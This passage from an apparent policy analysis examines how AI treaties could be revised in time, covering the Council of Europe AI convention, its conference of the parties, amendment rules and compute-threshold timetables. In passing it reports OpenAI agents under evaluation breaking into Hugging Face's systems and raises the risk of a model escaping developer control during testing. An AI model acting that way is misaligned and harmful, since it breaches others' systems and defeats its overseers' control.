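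Supporters of government approval say it is worth the wait because governments cannot easily reject what they have already accepted. The history of the 1.5°C summary supports this only in part. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and the United States let the summary pass line by line in October 2018, then refused to welcome it in Katowice that December. But the approved summary also gave other governments a figure they could use once there was enough political support, and the parties took the 45% figure they adopted in Glasgow directly from it.

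Speed also has drawbacks. The UN panel released its September brief as an advance unedited version, which is fine for a warning but would be a poor basis for closing down a company's main project. A small group working quickly may also misread an incident or rely too heavily on one company's account of it. Experience with the Montreal Protocol suggests that the breadth of the question matters. Experts can answer "can this model carry out a serious cyberattack?" in weeks and show their working, but a question as broad as "how dangerous is AI?" tends to lead to the kind of argument that takes the IPCC years.

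Governments could approve the method instead of each result. At a COP they would agree on which abilities to test for, how to test them and what result should count as dangerous. The panel would then apply those tests to new models and report within, say, 60 days. A government could still object that the panel had run a test badly, but it could not reopen the question of whether the ability was dangerous. Because test methods age quickly, the panel would also need permission to replace a test that every model passes. Governments might accept that more readily if two separate teams had to agree that the new test measured the same ability as the old one.

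## The first AI treaty and its conference of the parties

One binding treaty on AI already provides for a COP. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention has not entered into force, so its COP has never met. The text gives the COP weaker powers than those of most bodies that advocates of an AI treaty would like to copy.

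### Five years from the first committee to signature

In September 2019 the Committee of Ministers, through which member governments run the Council of Europe, set up a group to study whether AI needed a legal framework. The group's feasibility study of December 2020 listed a framework convention as an option. Stoyanova (2025) notes in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the group saw the usual advantages in that model and wanted to avoid rigid rules that might obstruct innovation.

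A new committee received its negotiating mandate in June 2022. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reports that European Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave them negotiating instructions in November, so serious bargaining began only in spring 2023. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part, including the United States, Canada and Japan, but China, India and Russia did not. The negotiators finished in March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May.

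The first AI treaty took 23 months from mandate to adoption, nine fewer than the Kyoto Protocol. It moved faster partly because most of the governments were on friendly terms and many cared more about attracting signatories than about setting precise duties.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. After a year, 16 countries and the EU had signed it (Wahl, 2025, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). Albania brought the total to 21 on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

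On 23 October 2026, the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. No other signatory appears to have ratified since. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five needed for the treaty to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states. It also counts only once, although the EU has 27 member states.

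The EU took 20 months to ratify after signing. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) came nine months after the signature. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament gave its consent the following March by 455 votes to 101. The EU's own AI Act had entered into force a month before it signed, so it had little to change in its own law, and most of the delay seems to have been procedural.

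If four more signatories ratified in December 2026, including three Council of Europe members, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, 58 months after the negotiating mandate. The Paris Agreement, which needed 55 ratifications, took 59 months from its own mandate. A low ratification threshold therefore doesn't guarantee a quick start. Governments may see little urgency in ratifying the convention because it would change so little.

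### A conference without a calendar

Under Article 23 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), the parties will use the COP to discuss problems in applying the treaty, exchange information about new technology, consider amending or supplementing the treaty, and help settle disputes. They can also make recommendations on how to interpret the text. The Council of Europe (2024) says in its explanatory report that these recommendations are not legally binding, but it expects parties to take them into account in good faith.

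Recommendations could still be useful. Article 16 requires governments to make developers test AI systems, "where appropriate", before first use and after significant modification. If a company gave a released model much more computation to work with and the model became far better at hacking, the COP could recommend that parties treat the change as a significant modification. Parliaments would not have to ratify the recommendation.

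The COP has no fixed schedule. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes it "whenever necessary", and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. In principle it could meet within weeks of an incident, much sooner than an annual conference. However, the explanatory report states that the COP can be convened only at the request of a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers. The treaty's wording favours letting the Secretary General act without a request, and the explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation, but a dispute over this could delay a meeting in an emergency.

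The parties must adopt the COP's rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of entry into force. The convention sets no voting rule for recommendations and has no provision for a missed deadline. The climate COP has never agreed on its voting rule under similar conditions. Five or ten parties should find agreement easier than nearly 200 have, and Hoxtell expects the first states that ratify to have a decisive influence on the COP's role.

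The COP also has no scientific panel. It may suggest ways to bring in experts, but it has to address those suggestions to the Committee of Ministers.

Article 24 requires each party to report, within two years of joining and "periodically thereafter", on what it has done to apply the treaty to public bodies and companies. If the convention took effect in April 2027, the first reports would be due by April 2029. Article 25 requires parties to exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant AI risks, including those that arise in research. Neither article requires a government to tell the COP what its companies' newest models can do.

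### Why one party can stop an amendment

The COP cannot amend the convention itself. Article 28 sets out a longer route:

1. A party, the Committee of Ministers or the COP proposes an amendment.
2. The COP gives its opinion on any proposal that came from a party or the Committee.
3. The Committee of Ministers decides whether to approve it.
4. The amendment takes effect thirty days after every party has accepted it.

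The Committee represents the Council of Europe's members, including those that have not joined the convention. If the United States or Japan became a party, it would have no vote at that stage. Like San Marino, it could still block the amendment at the last step by refusing to accept it or never replying. Under tacit acceptance, by contrast, a party that does not reply is treated as having accepted. If the Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol had needed every party's acceptance, it would still not be in force, because Belarus and Ukraine never ratified it.

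According to the explanatory report, the drafters wanted all parties to participate equally and the treaty to "evolve in a uniform manner", which avoids having two versions in force at once. They intended the amendment procedure mainly for minor procedural and technical changes, and expected states to make major changes through protocols. Many other treaties make minor technical changes the easiest to adopt, but under this one even a small correction to the definition of an AI system would need every party's consent. A major new protocol could set easier conditions for its own entry into force.

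A government can change its own position much faster. It can revise its declaration on how it will deal with private companies at any time, and it can leave the convention on little more than three months' notice.

### How much frontier development the treaty covers

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For other companies, each government must address the risks from AI but can choose how. It can apply the convention's principles to them, as Norway has declared it will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has chosen. According to the explanatory report, a government's measures can be administrative or even voluntary.

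The table applies these rules to a private company that develops a frontier model in a country that has joined.

| Activity | Position under the convention |
|---|---|
| Training a model that is not yet available for use | Exempt as research |
| Testing it before release | Exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| Using it inside the company | Unclear, because the text does not define "made available for use" |
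| Selling it to the public | The government must address the risks, by means it chooses |
| Supplying it to run a public service | Covered |
| Using it for national security | The government need not apply the convention, though other international law still applies |
| Using it for national defence | Outside the convention |

The research exemption is narrower than it looks. According to the explanatory report, systems that a company has released should in principle comply, "including in regard to their design and development". A regulator could therefore examine how the company had trained a model, but only after release. This is adequate for a biased recruitment tool, which harms people when employers use it, but much less so for a model that could escape its developer's control during testing.

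The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being evaluated. Their testing might have lost the convention's research exemption, since breaking into another company's systems can expose private data. Even without the exemption, a government that had joined the convention could have responded with voluntary guidance for its developers.

Membership is the larger gap. The United States signed in 2024, but Hoxtell considers ratification highly unlikely under the Trump administration. China has not signed, and it could join only if the Council of Europe invited it with the unanimous consent of the existing parties.

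In its ratification declaration, the EU promises to apply the convention's principles, through the AI Act, to companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU, including American developers. But the AI Act would bind those companies without the convention, so as of early December 2026 the convention adds almost nothing to any frontier developer's duties.

### The case for writing principles

Defenders of the convention would say that it should be judged by its drafters' purpose, which was to protect people's existing rights when governments and companies use AI. General principles suit that purpose because they go out of date slowly. The convention contains no compute threshold or list of tests. Its definition of an AI system covers machines that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, including decisions that may influence "physical or virtual environments". That wording covers today's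 AI agents, although most of them appeared after the negotiations ended.

The drafting history offers some support. The preparatory group published the treaty's main building blocks in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the final text kept them. Hoxtell also points to the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which is still in use decades after its adoption. Its defenders attribute this longevity to its focus on rights and principles.

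A court can apply such principles to a technology the drafters never saw. If a welfare office let an AI agent decide who receives benefits, a claimant could rely on the duties to provide information and a way to complain, whatever model the office had bought. Stoyanova argues that the principles may also help courts develop human rights law. This kind of updating needs no amendment, but a claimant may wait years for a judgment.

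The convention's preamble also allows for "further instruments to address specific issues". An early Council of Europe draft referred to "binding or non-binding instruments" for specific sectors, and the shorter final wording permits both. One voluntary instrument, HUDERIA, is already in use. The negotiating committee published this method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law in November 2024. Any country can use it without joining the treaty, and about 100 people from 30 countries attended a training session in June 2025. HUDERIA has therefore reached governments before the convention has bound any of them, which supports the case for soft law as much as the case for the treaty.

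These principles, like most general ones, last partly because they require little. Governments may "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing law can be enough. Under Article 12, they are to promote reliable AI "as appropriate", through measures that "could include" quality and security requirements. The COP could supply more detail, and the Council of Europe's *The Conference of the Parties* gives it the task of the treaty's "modernisation". But the COP's recommendations would have to make up for duties that the parties left out of the text.

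### What negotiators of a stricter treaty could expect

The two hardest disputes in the negotiations provide the most useful evidence for a frontier treaty. The EU wanted the convention to cover private companies by default, with a right to opt out. The United States refused, with backing from Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. Hoxtell describes the result as an opt-in system, but the final text is slightly stronger because it requires every party to address private-sector risks. Stoyanova finds that the drafters lowered the level of protection during the talks, partly by regulating companies only indirectly.

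The positions were reversed on national security. American officials wanted the convention to cover it, partly so that a government such as China's could not join without accepting limits on its security services. The European Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree.

A frontier treaty would need to regulate private companies directly, and probably some security uses too. Friendly democracies could not agree on either in a treaty with mild duties and no penalties, which suggests that agreement between the United States and China would be considerably harder. The United States took its position, however, because the Biden administration had no law from Congress letting it regulate AI companies this way, and its negotiators did not want to get ahead of domestic policy. If Congress passed such a law, a later administration could accept more duties.

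The convention is weaker evidence about how fast a COP could revise a frontier treaty. Its parties have not tried to revise anything, and the text contains no number that will soon need changing. The amendment rule may not reflect a considered choice about AI, since most of the final clauses follow the Council of Europe's standard models, according to the explanatory report. The rule does little harm in a treaty of principles, but in a treaty with a compute threshold it would let any one party keep an outdated threshold in force indefinitely.

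## A worked timetable for revising one AI obligation

Suppose a treaty on frontier AI is in force and requires any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to pass a specified safety test before release. Scientists then find that developers can produce the same dangerous abilities with a third of the computation, and that dangerous models now pass the test. The parties want to lower the threshold to about 3 × 10²⁵ operations and replace the test.

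### Five routes, month by month

The table covers this change from the first request for evidence until companies have to comply. Figures marked with an asterisk are assumptions, and the rest come from the treaty records.

| Procedure | Evidence | Proposal | Adoption | Legal effect | Domestic law | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment with ratification | 9 | 6* | 84 | 27 | 0* | 126 |
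| New protocol | 9 | 6* | 32 | 86 | 0* | 133 |
| COP guideline | 9 | 6* | 16 | Never binding | 12* | 43 |
| Montreal-style adjustment | 9 | 12* | 0 | 8 | 12* | 41 |
| Standing technical body | 3* | 0* | 1* | 3* | 12* | 19 |

The ozone treaty's technology panel took nine months to report on a faster HCFC phase-out. A technical body that tests models itself might need only three, as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report did. The proposal column uses six months, the average wait for a yearly COP. An adjustment also needs six months' notice, which raises the average to twelve months.

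The amendment row combines the Doha Amendment's negotiation with the Kigali Amendment's much quicker ratification. The protocol row follows the Kyoto Protocol, and the guideline row follows the tobacco treaty's advice on packaging. The technical body's three months before legal effect match the time EU institutions have to object to certain rule changes.

The table adds no time for domestic implementation to the amendment or the protocol, because governments often pass the necessary laws before they ratify. It assumes a year for the other routes. The EU has recently been both faster and slower than that. The latest changes to the EU AI Act were proposed on 19 November 2025 (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*), and the Parliament and Council passed them less than eight months later (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only on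 2 August 2026, two years after the Act entered into force (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

The next table converts the totals into doublings of AI time horizons. As before, revision time runs only from the formal proposal until the change becomes binding.

| Procedure | Revision time (months) | Doublings over the total, one every 3.6 months | Doublings over the total, one every 7 months | Longest step |
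|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | 117 | 35 | 18 | Negotiation |
| New protocol | 124 | 37 | 19 | Ratification |
| COP guideline | Never binds | 12 | 6 | Negotiation |
| Adjustment | 20 | 11 | 6 | Waiting for the COP, and domestic law |
| Technical body | 4 | 5 | 3 | Domestic law |

The larger numbers can't be taken literally, because eleven doublings from today's week-long tasks would mean tasks that take a person about forty years, and no one could test a model on those. The ranking of the routes is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the doubling time. At the slower pace, even the technical body would finish when horizons were more than six times as long as at the start.

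The new threshold would also be out of date by the time it took effect. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a figure that was right when the scientists began would be about six times too high after 19 months and 43 times too high after 41. The parties could allow for this by choosing a lower number, but they would have to guess the rate. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the yearly gain that range from 3 to 60 times. At the top of that range, the figure would be about 650 times too high after 19 months.

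The guideline row also makes its procedure look better than it is, because a guideline can recommend a new test but cannot lower a binding threshold. But a regulator whose national law lets it choose the test could switch as soon as the COP adopted the guideline, after 31 months rather than 43.

The amendment row is optimistic in a different way, because the Kigali Amendment took effect after 27 months only for the countries that ratified early. It took 59 months to take effect for China and 75 for the United States, the two countries an AI amendment would most need to cover.

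### What a faster vote would save

In the adjustment row, adoption takes no time because the parties can adopt a prepared text within a single session. A voting rule saves time only when failure to reach consensus would have delayed the decision until the next session. The table below compares that saving with those from other changes to the adjustment route.

| Version of the adjustment route | Total months | Doublings, one every 3.6 months | Doublings, one every 7 months |
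|---|---|---|---|
| COP meets every year | 41 | 11.4 | 5.9 |
| COP meets every two years | 47 | 13.1 | 6.7 |
| COP meets every year, but consensus fails once | 53 | 14.7 | 7.6 |
| COP meets every year, and domestic law takes two months | 31 | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| The same, with three months for evidence, two for notice and two for legal effect | 15 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

A COP that votes but meets every two years would finish only six months sooner than a COP that meets yearly but loses a whole session because it fails to reach consensus. Voting is still worth having, because consensus can fail more than once, as the parties to the tobacco treaty found with e-cigarettes. But a government that wanted faster revision could gain nearly as much by preparing its own law in advance, which saves ten months and needs no other country's agreement. The United States has a law of this kind for trade in endangered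 species.

The last row is the most encouraging for supporters of a COP. With domestic laws already prepared, a COP takes 15 months, which is faster than a technical body whose decisions have to wait a year for domestic law. A technical body with the same preparation would need only nine months.

Overlapping the steps also saves time. The ozone parties took 18 months to go from asking their panel about HCFCs to being bound by the faster phase-out, while the table allows 29 months for the same steps. They were quicker mainly because governments submitted proposals while the panel was still working, and the panel reported just before the annual meeting.

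Short notice would be a problem for developers in the middle of a training run. Runs usually last two to six months, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. The study suggests that regulators publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall. A sudden change would do less harm under this obligation than under a ban on training, because the developer could finish the run and would only have to test the model before release.

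### The EU can change its threshold in months, but had not

The nearest real equivalent of the technical body is the European Commission, which can update a threshold in the EU AI Act. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The Commission must update that figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, a change to a law that legislators have empowered it to make.

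According to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, the Commission consults experts from every member state, adopts the change, and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. The change takes effect if neither objects within three months, though either can extend that period by another three. It can take effect sooner if both say they will not object. This is a form of tacit acceptance in which only two bodies, rather than nearly 200 countries, can object.

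*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on pausing AI development, cites this power as a way to revise thresholds quickly. The Commission has been slow to use it. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. In September, 25 months after the Commission received the power, *Beyond Training* (2026) still gave the threshold as 10²⁵.

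Part of the difficulty may be that people disagree about what the threshold is for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. Erben and colleagues would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They estimate that training computation grows four- to fivefold a year, so under their approach the threshold should normally rise. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10²⁵ by August 2026 were very uncertain, with an upper end of about 2,000, far more than a regulator could examine closely.

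The invented treaty needs the opposite change because its threshold is meant to cover a particular dangerous ability even as that ability gets cheaper to produce. If the text did not state that purpose, the parties could agree that the threshold was out of date but disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

### Clauses that update themselves

Drafters could avoid some of these delays by writing future changes into the treaty.

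The 1999 Montreal Convention on air travel limits what airlines must pay for such things as lost baggage, and it already uses a formula to update those limits. Every five years, the International Civil Aviation Organization compares the limits with inflation. If prices have risen by more than 10%, it announces higher limits, which take effect after six months unless a majority of the parties object within the first three months. The limits have risen three times this way, most recently in December 2024. Airlines have no practical way to manipulate the inflation figures.

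AI has no comparable index. Erben and colleagues consider a formula that keeps the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, but they warn that leading developers could time their disclosures to influence it. The formula would also raise the invented treaty's threshold when it should fall. If the largest run grew fivefold in a year and the computation needed for last year's dangerous ability fell to a third, the threshold would rise fivefold, and the ratio of the threshold to the computation needed would be fifteen times what it was.

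A formula based on efficiency would move the threshold in the right direction, but how fast it should move is unknown. Under Barnett's range of estimates, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations should fall to between 3 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁴ after one year. The starting number may matter more than the formula. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four treaty proposals whose outright bans begin at thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. That thousandfold difference equals more than six years of efficiency gains at threefold a year. Starting low would allow more time for revisions but would require testing many harmless models.

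Expiry dates force governments to make a decision, though not necessarily a good one. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. The Kyoto Protocol's binding emission targets, by contrast, lapsed. If an AI threshold had an expiry date, a government that wanted no threshold could get that result by refusing to renew it.

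The EU reversed this default for the Commission's power to change the threshold. The power lasts five years and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. An AI treaty could renew its threshold the same way and let only the exemptions expire. A developer that wanted to keep an exemption would then have a reason to provide up-to-date evidence.

Limits can also tighten on fixed dates without a further decision, as the ozone treaty's limits on HCFCs do. An AI threshold could halve every six months unless the COP voted to stop it, so governments that wanted looser rules would have to find a majority. But they might find one as the date approaches. The EU's duties for many high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them less than a month beforehand. National Law Review gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems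 and August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys.

If stopping the schedule required consensus instead of a vote, one cautious government could keep it running. Countries that host frontier developers would probably refuse to sign a treaty with that rule, since a schedule based on a bad guess could eventually cover almost every model they produced.

Emergency powers could cover the months between meetings. Under the International Health Regulations, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an emergency and issue temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless renewed. But governments do not have to follow these recommendations. In early 2020 the WHO advised against travel restrictions, and many governments imposed them anyway.

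A binding emergency power would still depend on domestic law. If a country needed a year to put each change into its own law, a 30-day emergency threshold like the one Scher and colleagues propose would expire eleven months before any company there had to obey it. Emergency powers are therefore useful only where domestic law applies the treaty body's decisions automatically.

A duty to achieve an outcome would need the fewest revisions. The treaty could require a developer to show that its model would not give an amateur substantial help with a major cyberattack, rather than name a test. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general ban similarly needs fewer revisions than its list of chemicals. The EU AI Act also puts the outcome first, since a model's capabilities alone can bring it under the Act's stricter duties.

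This matters for abilities that come from extra computation while a model is running. *Beyond Training* finds that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American one imposes any duty based on that computation, so lowering either threshold would not help. An outcome duty would cover a model that gains abilities this way.

Someone still has to decide what counts as enough proof. Without an agreed test, the American regulator might approve a model that the Chinese regulator would reject, and a developer could not know in advance what evidence either would accept. The COP would have fewer rules to revise, but the regulators would face the same scientific questions every time a developer wanted to release a model.

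### When limits slow the technology

Supporters of strict limits can object that these calculations assume AI will keep improving at its present pace. A treaty that restricted development would slow that pace and give the parties more time to revise their obligations.

The slower procedures would be fast enough only if AI progress slowed a great deal. For capabilities to double only once during the 41 months of the basic adjustment route, progress would have to be about eleven times slower than it is now. Even for the technical body's 19 months, it would have to be five times slower.

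The invented obligation would do little to slow AI development, because it restricts release but not training. A developer whose model failed the test could still use it internally, including to help build the next one. Lost sales might reduce the money available for training, but probably not by enough to change the timetable much.

A worldwide cap on training computation would do more. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that progress depends on the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. Computation grows four- to fivefold a year, and efficiency might triple. A perfect cap would stop only the growth in computation, which would leave about two-fifths of the current pace and a doubling time of eight or nine months, somewhat longer than in the tables' seven-month column. If efficiency improved 60-fold a year, the top of Barnett's range, the doubling time would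 lengthen only to about five months.

The cap might also slow efficiency gains, because researchers need computation to test new methods. But Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict some research directly if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. Barnett co-wrote Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which includes such restrictions, so the two are not independent sources. The argument holds as long as efficiency keeps improving without larger training runs.

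Timing also matters because limits on human researchers would achieve much less once models can do most AI research themselves. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run. Developers could therefore use a trained model to keep finding better methods without another large training run. Barnett also considers efficiency gains almost impossible to reverse, since governments cannot make people forget a published method.

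The objection therefore holds for a treaty that covers every country with a serious developer, caps training, restricts research into more efficient methods, and takes effect before AI can do that research alone. Its parties could probably manage with a yearly COP. They would still need to watch for research that evades the restrictions, because each gain in efficiency would weaken the cap and let progress speed up again.

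A treaty cannot slow AI development until governments and companies start to apply it, so none of this helps during negotiations. The prospect of limits could even speed up development for a time. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it begins, and companies would have a similar reason to start their largest training runs early.
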